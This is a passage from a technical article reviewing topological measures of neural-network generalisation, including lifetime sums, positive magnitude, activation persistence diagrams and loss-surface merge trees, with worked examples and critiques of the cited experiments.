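A recorded trajectory is a finite set of points, so its dimension is zero and the bounds based on PH dimension don't strictly apply to it. *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms* (Andreeva, Dupuis et al., 2024) avoids this problem by working directly with the quantities used to estimate a dimension, without taking a limit. Earlier work estimated a dimension from the growth of the lifetime sum, but no theorem connected the sum itself to the generalisation gap. Andreeva and colleagues prove one, along with a similar theorem for a quantity they call positive magnitude. Apart from technical conditions, both theorems need only a bounded loss and a distance that limits how much the loss can differ between two networks.

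### Two measures of a finite trajectory

The lifetime sum adds up the spanning tree's edge lengths, each raised to the power alpha. For the five points in the first section, it is 15 at alpha 1 and 7.6 at alpha 0.5. The theorem allows any alpha from 0 to 1. Andreeva and colleagues use 1 in their experiments, so their lifetime sum is the length of the tree. A trajectory that settles into tight clusters has a short tree.

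Magnitude measures the effective number of distinct points in a set. It gives each point *b* a weight β(*b*), chosen so that for every point *a*

Σ e^(−distance from *a* to *b*) β(*b*) = 1

where the sum runs over all points *b*, including *a* itself. The magnitude is the sum of the weights. Two points at distance *d* have equal weights, so β(1 + e^−*d*) = 1 and the magnitude is 2/(1 + e^−*d*). This is 1.05 at distance 0.1, 1.46 at distance 1 and 1.99 at distance 5. Two points that nearly coincide count as one, and two distant points count as two.

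Magnitude is calculated after multiplying all the distances by a scale *s*. It is close to the number of points when *s* is very large and close to 1 when *s* is very small.

Weights can be negative. For example, if one network lies at distance 0.5 from each of four others, which lie at distance 1 from one another, the four outer networks have weights of 0.62 and the central one has a weight of −0.51, so the magnitude is 1.98. Positive magnitude sums only the positive weights, which gives 2.49. The two agree when the scale is large enough, because all the weights are then positive.

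Magnitude does not use connected components or loops. Andreeva and colleagues call it topological, while Leroux and colleagues class it as geometric.

### From a covering number to a spanning tree

The proof for the lifetime sum starts from a covering number, N(δ), the smallest number of balls of radius δ that cover the trajectory. With high probability, every network on the trajectory has a generalisation gap of at most

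2Lδ + 2B√(2 log N(δ) / *n*) + a term for dependence on the data

where *n* is the number of training examples, B is the largest possible loss and L limits how fast the loss can change with distance. The first term is the cost of replacing each network by the centre of its ball, and the second is the cost of controlling all the centres at once.

The spanning tree limits the covering number in three steps:

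1. Place as many disjoint balls of radius δ/2 as possible, each centred on a point of the trajectory. Call their number P. Balls of radius δ around the same centres cover the whole trajectory, because any point they missed could be the centre of one more disjoint ball. So N(δ) is at most P.
2. If P is more than 1, the tree has to leave every ball to reach the others. The path from a ball's centre to the first point outside it is longer than δ/2. One edge can leave two balls at once by joining them, so at most two balls share such a path. The tree is therefore at least (P/2) × (δ/2) long.
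3. It follows that N(δ) is at most 1 + 4E/δ, where E is the length of the tree. The extra 1 covers the case P = 1.

Andreeva and colleagues then choose δ = B/(L√*n*), which gives the bound for alpha = 1:

gap ≤ 2B√(2 log(1 + 4L√*n* E/B) / *n*) + 2B/√*n* + 3B√((I + log(1/γ)) / (2*n*))

Here γ is the probability that the bound fails, and I measures how strongly the trajectory depends on the training data.

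The bound for positive magnitude has the same last term, but its other terms are (2/*s*) log PMag + *s*B²/*n*, where PMag is the positive magnitude after multiplying all distances by L*s*. Without using covering numbers, the proof bounds how well the losses of some network on the trajectory can match random signs assigned to the training examples. The equation that defines the weights turns this into a sum over networks. Leaving out the negative weights can only increase the sum, so the theorem uses positive magnitude.

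### A correct bound and a useful ranking

Suppose there are 50,000 training examples, B and L are 1, the tree has length 100 and the trajectory is independent of the data (I = 0). At γ = 0.05, the three terms are 0.043, 0.009 and 0.016, which add up to 0.068. Doubling the tree's length raises the total to only 0.069, because the length appears inside a logarithm.

Simply counting the networks gives a tighter bound here. A trajectory of 5,000 networks has a covering number of at most 5,000 at any radius, including zero. Putting 5,000 into the covering bound with δ = 0 replaces the first two terms, which add up to 0.052, with 0.037. The lifetime sum improves on this only if the tree is shorter than about 0.15. If the distance is the share of training examples on which two networks differ in being right or wrong, neighbouring networks in the tree would have to differ on fewer than about 1.5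 of the 50,000 examples on average.

However, the count is the same for every trajectory of 5,000 networks, so it can't rank them. The lifetime sum can differ between trajectories, and taking its logarithm and square root doesn't change their order, so even a loose bound can rank them very well. The theorem doesn't guarantee a good ranking, because it gives only an upper bound.

### Why the data term is there

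The term I, the total mutual information, compares the real process with a hypothetical one in which the trajectory and the training set are independent. It is the logarithm of the largest ratio, over all events involving both, of an event's real probability to its probability under independence. For example, if there are eight equally likely training sets and each leads to a different trajectory, a given training set and its trajectory occur together with probability 1/8, compared with 1/64 under independence. The ratio is 8, so I is log 8, or about 2.08.

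Without the term I, the theorem would be false. If an optimiser jumped straight to a network that had memorised 50,000 random labels and then stopped moving, the tree would have length 0, but the generalisation gap would be about 90 percentage points. The bound could then hold only if I were at least about 8,800.

Computing I would require the probability of every possible set of trajectories for every possible training set, but one training run supplies only a single sample. Andreeva and colleagues know of no method for evaluating I, so they test whether the topological part of the bound correlates with the generalisation gap and do not estimate the bound.

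### Replacing the data term with stability

In their 2025 paper on stability, Tuci and colleagues replace I with a measure of how much training changes when the data change. Suppose we swap J training examples for new ones, retrain with the same random choices and compare the two trajectories. The algorithm is stable with parameter β if every network on the first trajectory has a counterpart on the second whose loss on any example differs by at most Jβ on average.

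The proof divides the training set into groups of J examples. If new examples replaced one group, the trajectory would no longer depend on the old group, which could then serve as an independent test set of J examples. The replacement changes the losses by at most Jβ. The bound on the expected gap therefore contains a complexity term that shrinks as 1/√J and a stability term, 2Jβ. Setting J = β^(−2/3) balances them, and both are then proportional to β^(1/3). With the lifetime sum E, the result is

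expected largest gap ≤ β^(1/3) × (2 + 2B + 2B × the average of √(2 log(1 + 4L√*n* E/B)))

This bound has no mutual information term, but it shrinks more slowly as the training set grows. If β falls as 1/*n*, the bound falls as 1/*n*^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many examples, compared with four times for a bound that falls as 1/√*n*. Even a β proportional to 1/*n* can be large. For smooth convex problems, Tuci and colleagues derive a worst-case β of order T²/*n* after T steps, and with 5,000 steps T² is 25 million.

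The new bound also holds only on average over training sets, whereas the earlier one holds with high probability. It covers only Euclidean distance between weights, not the loss-based distance, which compares two networks by their losses on the training examples.

Every remaining quantity can be measured in principle, so Tuci and colleagues could estimate the size of a bound. They continued training a vision transformer (ViT), which splits an image into patches and learns how they relate, and GraphSage, which classifies graphs. To estimate β, they replaced 50 training examples and compared the trajectories over 500 steps. The table shows the runs with a batch size of 64. Gaps and bounds are in percentage points.

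| Network | Learning rate | β × 10,000 | Largest gap | Reported bound | Bound with the best J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.0001 | 4.72 | 10.2 | 104.4 | 68 |
| ViT | 0.00001 | 2.16 | 7.2 | 68.5 | 53 |
| GraphSage | 0.0001 | 2.56 | 5.5 | 75.6 | 56 |
| GraphSage | 0.00001 | 0.64 | 4.6 | 47.8 | 35 |

The last column corrects an error in the choice of J. The value of J that minimises the bound 2√(2 log T / J) + 2Jβ is proportional to (log T)^(1/3), but the paper's formula uses the power −1/3. With the correct power, all four bounds fall below 100 points and are seven to ten times the true gap. The estimates of β are optimistic, since nobody can check the loss on every possible input.

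These bounds use T, the number of networks on the trajectory, in place of the lifetime sum, so the table tests stability rather than topology. Within each architecture, the order also follows the learning rate, since the higher rate gives a larger β and a wider gap.

### Rankings of transformers and graph networks

Andreeva and colleagues tested the rankings on three vision transformers (ViT, Swin and CaiT, with 2.7 to 8.1 million weights) and two graph networks, GraphSage and GatedGCN. The transformers classified CIFAR images, and the graph networks classified MNIST digits converted into graphs of image regions.

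They started each grid from a network with 100% training accuracy and continued training for 5,000 steps, usually with Adam, at six learning rates and six batch sizes. The 36 runs in a transformer grid are therefore continuations of one trained network, which is a narrower test than comparing 36 networks trained from scratch. They defined the gap as the final training accuracy minus the lowest of the test accuracies they measured every 100 steps. This fits the theorem, which concerns the worst network on the trajectory. When they used the final test accuracy for ViT on CIFAR-10, the lifetime sum still beat the PH dimension.

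The table shows the results for the loss-based distance, computed from about 10% of the training examples. The columns for learning rate and batch size give Kendall's tau when only that setting varies, and Ψ is the average of the two.

| Network and data | PH dimension: learning rate | PH dimension: batch size | PH dimension: Ψ | Lifetime sum: learning rate | Lifetime sum: batch size | Lifetime sum: Ψ |
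|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 0.93 | −0.67 | 0.13 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 0.77 | −0.71 | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Swin, CIFAR-10 | 0.97 | −0.57 | 0.19 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Swin, CIFAR-100 | 0.69 | −0.47 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| CaiT, CIFAR-10 | 0.91 | −0.19 | 0.36 | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| CaiT, CIFAR-100 | 0.67 | −0.13 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
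| GraphSage, MNIST | −0.28 | −0.26 | −0.27 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| GatedGCN, MNIST | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.72 |

The lifetime sum has a higher Ψ in every row. On the transformers, the two measures do equally well when the learning rate varies, so the whole advantage comes from batch size. When batch size varies, their tau values in five of the six transformer experiments are equal or almost equal in size but opposite in sign, such as −0.71 and 0.71. Reversing an order reverses the sign of tau, so one measure probably rises steadily with batch size while the other falls steadily. If so, batch size itself would rank the runs as well as the lifetime sum does. Likewise, several measures have a tau of exactly 0.69 for learning rate on Swin with CIFAR-100, as expected if each simply rises with the learning rate.

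The graph networks give stronger evidence, because the lifetime sum was a useful predictor there and the PH dimension was not. Switching to plain stochastic gradient descent restored the PH dimension's correlation for ViT on CIFAR-10, so its weakness on batch size may be specific to Adam.

Euclidean distance worked less well for some transformers. On ViT with CIFAR-10, Ψ for the lifetime sum fell from 0.81 to 0.32. Andreeva and colleagues suspect this is partly because they had to compress the weight vectors to fit them in memory, which can change the distances by about 5%. For Swin on CIFAR-100, they give two Euclidean values of Ψ, 0.74 and 0.46, without explaining the difference. The Euclidean results matter because the bound without mutual information covers only the Euclidean version.

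Positive magnitude at scale √*n* did about as well as the lifetime sum on the transformers. At scale 0.01, it stayed close to 1 for the graph networks and had Ψ values of only 0.17 and 0.35. There is no rule yet for choosing the scale on a new problem.

### The effect of step size

The PH dimension does not depend on the overall scale of a trajectory, but the lifetime sum at alpha = 1 grows in proportion to that scale and so contains direct information about step size.

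A simple inequality makes this precise. Joining the networks in the order the optimiser visited them gives a spanning tree, and the minimum spanning tree can't be longer. The lifetime sum is therefore at most the total distance the optimiser travelled. With plain stochastic gradient descent, each step is the learning rate times the length of the gradient, so

E ≤ learning rate × the sum of the gradient lengths

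In a space with millions of dimensions, networks from consecutive training steps are usually also close neighbours in space, so the lifetime sum is probably close to the total distance travelled. The total distance is a natural baseline because computing it requires no spanning tree and only the current and previous weights need to be stored. For the loss-based version, the equivalent baseline is the sum of the changes in loss from one step to the next.

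Andreeva and colleagues compared the lifetime sum with gradient variance, a measure of how much the gradient differs between batches. For ViT on CIFAR-10, the lifetime sum, gradient variance and positive magnitude performed almost equally. They say they want to show that the shape of the trajectory matters, not to beat existing measures. But if gradient variance and the lifetime sum mostly reflect how far the optimiser moves at each step, the experiment doesn't show that shape matters.

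With the learning rate fixed, the lifetime sum still ranked runs with different batch sizes in most experiments. This is only a partial control, because a larger batch makes the gradient less noisy and so also changes the steps. In their 2026 paper on the edge of stability, Tuci and colleagues found that the correlations between lifetime sums and the gap were consistent across training runs. But nobody seems to have tested lifetime sums with the partial correlations and comparisons between seeds used in the 2024 retest of the PH dimension.

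### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, then generates new ones from pure noise by removing it in steps. Dupuis, Shariatian and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models*, apply the lifetime-sum theorem to these models. Here the generalisation gap is the difference in denoising loss between test and training images. They prove that the error of the generated distribution depends on this gap, the training loss, the finite size of the dataset and the approximations made during generation.

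They trained models with Adam on photographs of butterflies and flowers and on MNIST, varying the learning rate and batch size. The lifetime sum correlated strongly with the gap on butterflies and flowers. On MNIST the picture was less clear, and they link this to models that had not converged. For the 16 flower models, they list every value, which allows a comparison with the settings:

| Predictor | Kendall's tau with the gap |
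|---|---|
| Batch size divided by learning rate | 0.91 |
| Lifetime sum | 0.83 |
| Positive magnitude, scale √*n* | 0.83 |
| Squared gradient length times batch size | 0.72 |
| Positive magnitude, scale 0.01 | 0.53 |

The ratio of two settings chosen by the engineer was a better predictor than any measured quantity. The retest found the same for image classifiers, where the inverse ratio ranked the networks almost perfectly. The lifetime sum also predicts performance less well than it predicts the generalisation gap, with a tau of 0.60 for test loss.

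One result favours the lifetime sum over the learning rate as a predictor of the generalisation gap. At a batch size of 128, lowering the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.00001 raised the lifetime sum from 637 to 1,005 and widened the gap from 0.089 to 0.128. The distance here is loss-based, so smaller steps in the weights need not produce a shorter tree. In the transformer experiments, a higher learning rate probably widened the gap. The lifetime sum correlated positively with the gap in both cases, whereas predicting the gap from the learning rate alone would require knowing in advance which way the effect runs.

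For the flower models, assuming 1,000 training images and B = 1, the gap grows by a factor of 2.7 between the run with the narrowest gap and the run with the widest, while the lifetime-sum term of the bound grows by only about 3%. For positive magnitude at scale 0.01, the term (2/*s*) log PMag is about 660 for the run with the narrowest gap, where the gap is only 0.048. The term is therefore useless as a bound, although it still has some value for ranking.

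### More training examples

Most of these experiments keep the training set fixed, but Tuci and colleagues, in the stability paper, also varied its size. They trained a small ViT and GraphSage with five training-set sizes, four learning rates and four batch sizes. They recorded 5,000 steps in every run and sampled 1,500 of them, so a larger training set did not add points to the cloud.

At a fixed learning rate, the lifetime sum rose with the number of training examples and then levelled off. More data normally narrows the generalisation gap, so ranking networks by lifetime sum across training-set sizes would tend to put them in the wrong order. This is consistent with the theory, because the bound multiplies the complexity term by β^(1/3), which should fall as the training set grows.

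For each training set size, Tuci and colleagues plotted the lifetime sum against the gap. The line was steeper for larger training sets, as their product formula predicts. They call this strong support for the theorem, but the line would also steepen if the gaps shrank while the lifetime sums stayed equally spread out. The correlation weakened as the training set grew, especially for GraphSage. They suggest this is because a good minimum is harder to reach with more data. Because they calculated the correlations separately for each size, the experiment does not test whether the full product of stability and complexity ranks networks trained on different amounts of data.

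## Persistence of neuron activations and the effect of depth

Two related studies treat the neurons of a trained network as points and estimate the generalisation gap from the persistence diagrams of those points, without using the training trajectory.

### Neurons that respond alike

*Computing the Testing Error without a Testing Set* (Corneanu, Madadi and colleagues, 2020) measures how close two neurons are by the correlation between their activations on the training images. If one neuron always outputs twice as much as another, their correlation is 1 and the distance between them is 0. In a convolutional layer, each filter counts as one neuron, and its activation is the filter's average output for an image. The Vietoris–Rips filtration then joins pairs of neurons in order from most to least correlated.

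Corneanu and colleagues reduce the H1 diagram to two numbers. The life, λ, is the average lifetime of the loops, and the midlife, μ, is the average midpoint between birth and death. For two loops at (0.2, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.8), the life is 0.25 and the midlife is 0.425. The estimate is linear:

estimated gap = *c*₁λ + *c*₂μ + *c*₃

The researchers fit the three constants separately for each architecture, using networks whose gaps they already know. The method therefore needs test data for those networks, but not for new ones.

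They tested it on object recognition, on recognising facial muscle movements and on labelling every pixel of an image. For object recognition, they trained six architectures on SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. They varied the learning rate and used 100%, 50% or 30% of the training data. On average, the gap correlated at −0.76 with life and 0.82 with midlife.

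Corneanu and colleagues left out one network at a time and estimated its test performance. The average error was 8.45 percentage points for object recognition, 5.52 for facial movements and 4.60 for pixel labelling. Among the object recognition architectures, the average error ranged from 4.92 for ResNet-18 to 15.26 for AlexNet. These estimates are far less accurate than those from a labelled test set, although Corneanu and colleagues describe them as equally accurate. With a test set of 10,000 images, the standard error for an accuracy of 80% is only 0.4 points.

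Leaving out a whole dataset is a harder test. For the four architectures tested both ways, the average error rose from 7.2 to 10.5 points. The error reached 22.46 points for a network with four convolutional layers when CIFAR-100 was left out.

Each fit covers one architecture, so depth can't explain these correlations, but the dataset and the number of training examples can, since both affect the generalisation gap and the activations. Corneanu and colleagues do not compare their estimates with a prediction from those two quantities. The test data also influenced training, because the learning rate fell whenever test performance stopped improving.

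### Cost and degenerate diagrams

Birdal and colleagues compared their PH dimension with this method and found that the method did not scale. They state that the computation it requires grows quadratically with the number of weights and linearly with the size of the dataset. They also found that, for many of their networks, the correlations were numerically unreliable and produced degenerate persistence diagrams.

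One possible cause is neurons that output the same value for every image, such as ReLU units that always output 0. Their activations have no variance, so their correlation with any other neuron is 0 divided by 0. Part of the computation comes from the triangles that H1 requires. Among 10,000 neurons, which Corneanu and colleagues consider a reasonable upper limit, there are 50 million pairs and 167 billion possible triangles. Most triangles can be left out of the calculation, and Corneanu and colleagues report that VGG-16 took 5 minutes and 15 seconds on a single processor. Averaging each filter's output keeps the number of neurons manageable but discards where in the image the filter responded.

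### The competition networks

In *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis*, Ballester, Corneanu and four co-authors adapted the method to larger networks. They took their networks from the 2020 competition on predicting generalisation, whose rules appear in Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020), *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*. Entrants submitted code that returned one number per network, meant to be larger for networks with wider gaps. The organisers published two sets of networks for practice, used two more for a public leaderboard and chose the winners on four hidden sets.

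Ballester's team used the two practice sets:

| | CIFAR-10 set | SVHN set |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 96, similar to VGG | 54, of a type called network in network |
| Convolutional layers | 2 or 6 | 6, 9 or 12 |
| Other settings varied | width, dense layers, dropout, weight decay, batch size | dropout, weight decay, batch size |

Each set contains one network for every combination of settings. The organisers scored entries by their lowest conditional mutual information, so a measure that only records depth scores 0.

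*Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (Natekar and Sharma, 2020) reports a score of 0.00 on the SVHN set for the VC-dimension, a classical measure of capacity computed from the architecture. Depth is the only architectural setting that varies in that set, so the VC-dimension is a stand-in for depth there.

### Sampling neurons and fitting a regression

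Ballester's team define the distance between two neurons as 1 − |correlation| and discard neurons with constant activations. An H0 death at 0.2 therefore means that two groups of neurons merged because a neuron in one had a correlation of 0.8 or −0.8 with a neuron in the other.

To save computation, they use 2,000 training images and 3,000 neurons. They score each neuron by the number of images for which it has the largest activation in the network, then sample neurons with probabilities based on these scores. At most 2,000 neurons can have a positive score, so at least 1,000 of the 3,000 are chosen at random from neurons that never had the largest activation. Neurons with positive scores are so much more likely to be drawn that nearly all of them should appear in every sample. The results are averaged over 20 samples per network, but these samples overlap, so the variation between them understates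 the uncertainty.

They then fit linear regressions that predict the gap from summaries of the H0 and H1 diagrams. These summaries included average lifetimes, the ten longest lifetimes, the entropy of the lifetimes, and the averages and standard deviations of births and deaths, with or without their squares. Averages and standard deviations of births and deaths worked best. The ten longest lifetimes did poorly, which suggests that the many short-lived features carry useful information.

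To test a regression, the team fitted it on half of the networks and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. They repeated this with five random splits. The score is R², the share of the variation in the gap that the regression predicts. An R² of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average gap, but R² can be negative on unseen networks.

They compared their results with regressions on the competition's three leading entries:

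- Natekar and Sharma's winning entry multiplies two numbers. One compares the spread of each class's internal representations with the distance between classes, and the other is the error rate on blends of two training images from the same class.
- *Robustness to Augmentations as a Generalization metric* (2021) describes an entry that penalises networks for mistakes on altered training images.
- The entry in *Ranking Deep Learning Generalization using Label Variation in Latent Geometry Graphs* (2020) uses a graph built from the network's internal representations.

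| Predictor | R², CIFAR-10 set | R², SVHN set |
|---|---|---|
| Winning entry | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| Altered images | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Graph of representations | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Persistence summaries | 0.56 | 0.93 |

The persistence summaries came second on both sets. On SVHN the difference from the winning entry was not statistically significant, but on CIFAR-10 the altered-images entry was far ahead. Its designers chose its penalties empirically, and these networks were public during the competition, so tuning may explain part of its lead.

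The comparison also favours the persistence summaries in two ways. First, each rival supplies one number per network, while the best CIFAR-10 regression uses 16 topological numbers. Four of these are always 0 because H0 births are 0, and the regression fits the other 12 to only 48 networks. Second, the team tried 11 combinations of summaries with H0, H1 or both, 33 regressions in all, and reports the best for each set. Choosing the best of 33 on the same networks that provide the final score makes that score somewhat optimistic.

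The three entries were also not the strongest possible rivals. *On Predicting Generalization using GANs* (2021) reports that a later method, which generates artificial test images, beat all three by a large margin on the tasks with CIFAR-10 images or VGG-like networks.

### Clusters by depth

When Ballester's team plotted the gap against the average and standard deviation of the deaths, the networks clustered clearly by depth. The CIFAR-10 networks separated into those with 2 and 6 convolutional layers, and the SVHN networks into those with 6, 9 and 12. The team notes that depth strongly influences the gap, so a summary that identifies a network's depth predicts much of its gap.

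In a hypothetical example, three equal-sized groups of networks, each with a different depth, have average gaps of 3, 5 and 7 points and a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group. Predicting the group's average for every network would give an R² of 0.91. The SVHN score of 0.93 could therefore come almost entirely from recognising depth. The team doesn't report the R² of depth alone, so readers can't tell how much the topology adds.

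The team used R² throughout, but the competition's own score would have helped because it holds depth fixed. A high R² doesn't guarantee a high competition score. The winning entry has an R² of 0.95 on the SVHN set, but Natekar and Sharma report an official score of 32.05 out of 100 for it on the same networks, although the two scales are not directly comparable.

Depth may affect the diagrams even without training. A neuron in a network with two convolutional layers responds to a small patch of the image, and neurons for neighbouring patches receive similar pixels. In a deeper network, many neurons respond to much larger regions. Computing the same summaries for untrained networks would show whether the clusters depend on learning.

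### Networks of equal depth

Within each depth group, Ballester's team consistently found that networks with a higher average and lower standard deviation of deaths, in both H0 and H1, had smaller generalisation gaps. They explain this by lower redundancy among neurons. If the spanning tree's edges are long, even the most similar neurons correlate only weakly, so the network has learned many different features and should generalise better.

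The trend among networks of equal depth is better evidence for a topological effect than the overall R², because depth can't produce it. But it appears only in scatter plots, without a correlation coefficient, and the other settings still vary within each equal-depth group. Each SVHN group contains 18 networks, with three dropout rates, two weight decay values and three batch sizes. Each CIFAR-10 group contains 48 networks, which also differ in width and number of dense layers.

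Dropout is the most obvious alternative explanation and could account for the whole pattern within a depth group. It often narrows the gap and probably also weakens the correlations between neurons, which lengthens the tree's edges. Comparing networks with the same depth and dropout rate would test this, but the SVHN set has only six networks for each comparison. The competition provides only one network per combination of settings, so comparing random seeds would require training new networks.

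If less redundancy is what helps, a simpler measure, the average absolute correlation between neurons, might predict the gap as well as a persistence diagram does. A follow-up by the same group moved in this direction by adding a training penalty that reduces the correlations between pairs of neurons, according to a survey by Ballester and colleagues.

The pattern seems to conflict with the earlier result of Corneanu and colleagues, in which networks with smaller gaps had a lower midlife. A loop's death equals its midlife plus half its lifetime, so the average death can rise while the average midlife falls only if the average lifetime rises by more than twice the fall in midlife. The two studies also make different comparisons, one between datasets within an architecture and the other between training settings within a dataset.

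The definition of distance might also explain the conflict. Corneanu and colleagues write that strongly correlated neurons connect first, but their formula uses the correlation itself as the distance, so these neurons would connect last. If their code follows the formula, a low midlife means weak correlations, and the two studies agree.

### Scores from weights

In their survey, Ballester and colleagues also describe an objection by Barbara and co-authors (2024), who argue that the dataset influences activations too much. Barbara and co-authors instead score each neuron using its weights and the weights that follow it, then use the differences between scores as distances. On very simple networks with two hidden layers, the average H0 lifetime predicted the generalisation gap slightly better than the activation method did.

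This measure can be computed without topology. Each neuron's score is a single number, so the neurons are points on a line, and their minimum spanning tree joins each point to the next. The tree's total length is the highest score minus the lowest, and the average lifetime is that range divided by one less than the number of neurons. Each regression also used values from successive moments in training, so any quantity that rises or falls steadily as the generalisation gap widens could fit well.

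### Images as points

Other researchers treat each image as a point whose coordinates are its activations in one layer. The survey reports that Akai and co-authors (2021) studied the H0 and H1 diagrams of output-layer activations and could not relate them to network performance.

Hazratian and Zia (2026), in *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, use H0 lifetimes as a baseline for their own measures. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and, at checkpoints during training, computed several measures from ordinary CIFAR-10 images. They compared these measures with accuracy on out-of-distribution images, which differ systematically from the training data. Their main measure, torsion, reflects the number of spanning trees in a graph that links similar images of the same class.

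| Measure | Spearman's rho with out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|
| Anisotropy (how unevenly the representations spread across directions) | 0.93 |
| Norm of the representations | −0.91 |
| Torsion | −0.88 |
| H0 lifetime | −0.70 |
| Ricci curvature (how much the neighbourhoods of linked images overlap) | 0.68 |

Shorter H0 lifetimes were associated with higher accuracy, but the norm and anisotropy, which require no graph or persistence diagram, correlated more strongly with accuracy. The p-values suggest that the rows may not cover the same checkpoints, since the usual formula gives about 20 checkpoints for H0 and about 45 for torsion.

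The checkpoints share one architecture, so depth can't explain any of these correlations. Training time could explain them, since accuracy and many properties of the representations change steadily during a run, and the comparison does not include the number of epochs as a baseline. The comparison also uses accuracy on shifted data, so it does not show whether H0 lifetimes predict the generalisation gap.

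## Persistence of the loss surface

The H0 diagram of the loss surface records basins and the barriers between them, including those in regions the optimiser never visits. Some experiments link more persistence to worse performance and others to better performance, although many researchers expect networks with smooth loss surfaces and few barriers to generalise well.

### A grid around one network

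To sample the surface, researchers start from a trained network with weights θ, choose a few directions δ₁ to δₙ in weight space, and compute the loss on a grid of nearby networks:

f(α₁, …, αₙ) = L(θ + α₁δ₁ + … + αₙδₙ)

L is the loss and each α is the distance moved along one direction, so the trained network is at the centre of the grid.

The directions are usually eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of weights. These eigenvectors are perpendicular, and each eigenvalue λ is the curvature of the loss along its eigenvector. Near a minimum, moving a small distance *t* along that eigenvector raises the loss by about λ*t*²/2. A network has as many eigenvectors as weights. Researchers take the two to five with the largest eigenvalues, because the loss changes fastest along them.

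The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of directions. *Visualizing Loss Functions as Topological Landscape Profiles* (Geniesse, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used 41 grid points per direction, which means evaluating 68,921 networks for three directions and 2.8 million for four. Five would take 116 million. *Landscaper* (Chen, Hadler and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software package for this kind of analysis, reports times of 73 seconds for a two-dimensional surface and 927 seconds for a three-dimensional one on a single graphics processor. If each further direction multiplied the time by the same factor, five would take about 42 hours.

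### Three basins along one line

Suppose ten grid points along one direction have losses of 2.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.6, 0.7, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. There are three minima, A at 0.1, C at 0.6 and B at 0.4, from left to right. Raising a threshold on the loss adds the points in order from lowest to highest:

| Threshold | Effect | Components |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A appears | 1 |
| 0.4 | B appears | 2 |
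| 0.6 | C appears | 3 |
| 0.7 | B and C merge | 2 |
| 0.9 | A merges with the other two | 1 |

When two basins merge, the deeper one survives, so C dies at 0.7 and B at 0.9, which gives the H0 points (0.6, 0.7) and (0.4, 0.9), while A never dies. B dies at the pass between A and C, on the far side of C from B. Barannikov, Korotin and colleagues (2019) prove in *Barcodes as summary of loss function's topology* that a minimum's death value is the lowest barrier on any path from it to a lower minimum. B's lifetime of 0.5 is therefore the least that the loss must rise for an optimiser at B to reach a lower minimum.

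The merge tree also records which components join. Its leaves are the minima and its branching points are the saddles, where two basins meet. In the example, the branches of B and C join at 0.7, and their shared branch joins A's at 0.9. The H0 diagram alone does not show whether C merged with A or with B.

The calculation resembles the one for neural persistence, but it adds grid points in order of loss instead of edges in order of strength. A new point is a minimum if none of its neighbours have been added yet, and a saddle if its neighbours belong to several components.

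Barannikov and colleagues applied this to fully connected networks small enough to sample a whole box of weight space instead of a slice. The networks had up to three hidden layers and learned a one-dimensional curve. The loss reached 200 or more within the box, but every barrier was below 1. With two neurons per hidden layer, the barriers were between 0.55 and 0.65 for one layer, 0.35 and 0.45 for two, and 0.1 and 0.3 for three. They state that, among minima with equal loss, those with lower barriers generalised better, but they give no figures. At equal loss, a lower barrier means a shorter lifetime, so this result links lower persistence to better generalisation.

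### Counting saddles and averaging lifetimes

In *Evaluating Loss Landscapes from a Topology Perspective*, Xie, Geniesse and colleagues (2024) sample the loss surface along two directions and summarise it by the number of saddles in its merge tree and the average persistence of the features in its persistence diagram.

They first trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with and without skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The average accuracy over four seeds was 92% with skip connections and 90% without. Removing the connections raised the number of saddles and lowered the average persistence, so lower persistence accompanied lower accuracy.

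The second experiment used physics-informed networks, whose loss penalises them for violating a physical equation. The equation described a wave and was harder to learn at higher wave speeds. The networks began to fail at a speed of about 7 on a scale from 1 to 10. As the speed rose, the number of saddles, the average persistence and the error all rose, so here higher persistence went with worse performance. This experiment used a single seed.

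The ten-point example shows how the average can mislead. Raising the loss at C from 0.6 to 0.8 removes the middle dip and leaves two basins:

| Summary | With the dip at C | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of saddles | 2 | 1 |
| Total lifetime | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Average lifetime | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Average lifetime, if A dies at the highest loss | 0.87 | 1.25 |

Without the dip, the surface is simpler. The number of saddles and the total lifetime fall, but both averages rise because the dip's lifetime was short. Two researchers studying the same networks could therefore report opposite signs if one used the total and the other the average.

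This probably explains the ResNet-20 result. With skip connections, the surface that Xie and colleagues show has one minimum and no saddles, so its average persistence must come from the basin that never dies. Their software presumably gives that basin the full range of losses as its lifetime, so each extra shallow minimum in the network without skip connections lowers the average. In the physics networks, the new basins must have been deep enough to raise it. In both experiments, the worse networks had more saddles, but neither experiment measured the generalisation gap.

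### SMAD

Chen and colleagues combine the depth and size of the basins into one score, the saddle–minimum average distance (SMAD):

SMAD = (1/|S|) Σ (*p*ᵢ/R) × (*w*ᵢ/N)

The symbols are:

- |S| is the number of minima that the merge tree connects to a saddle.
- *p*ᵢ is the height from minimum *i* to the first saddle on its branch.
- R is the highest loss on the grid minus the lowest.
- *w*ᵢ is the number of grid points in the basin of minimum *i*.
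- N is the total number of grid points.

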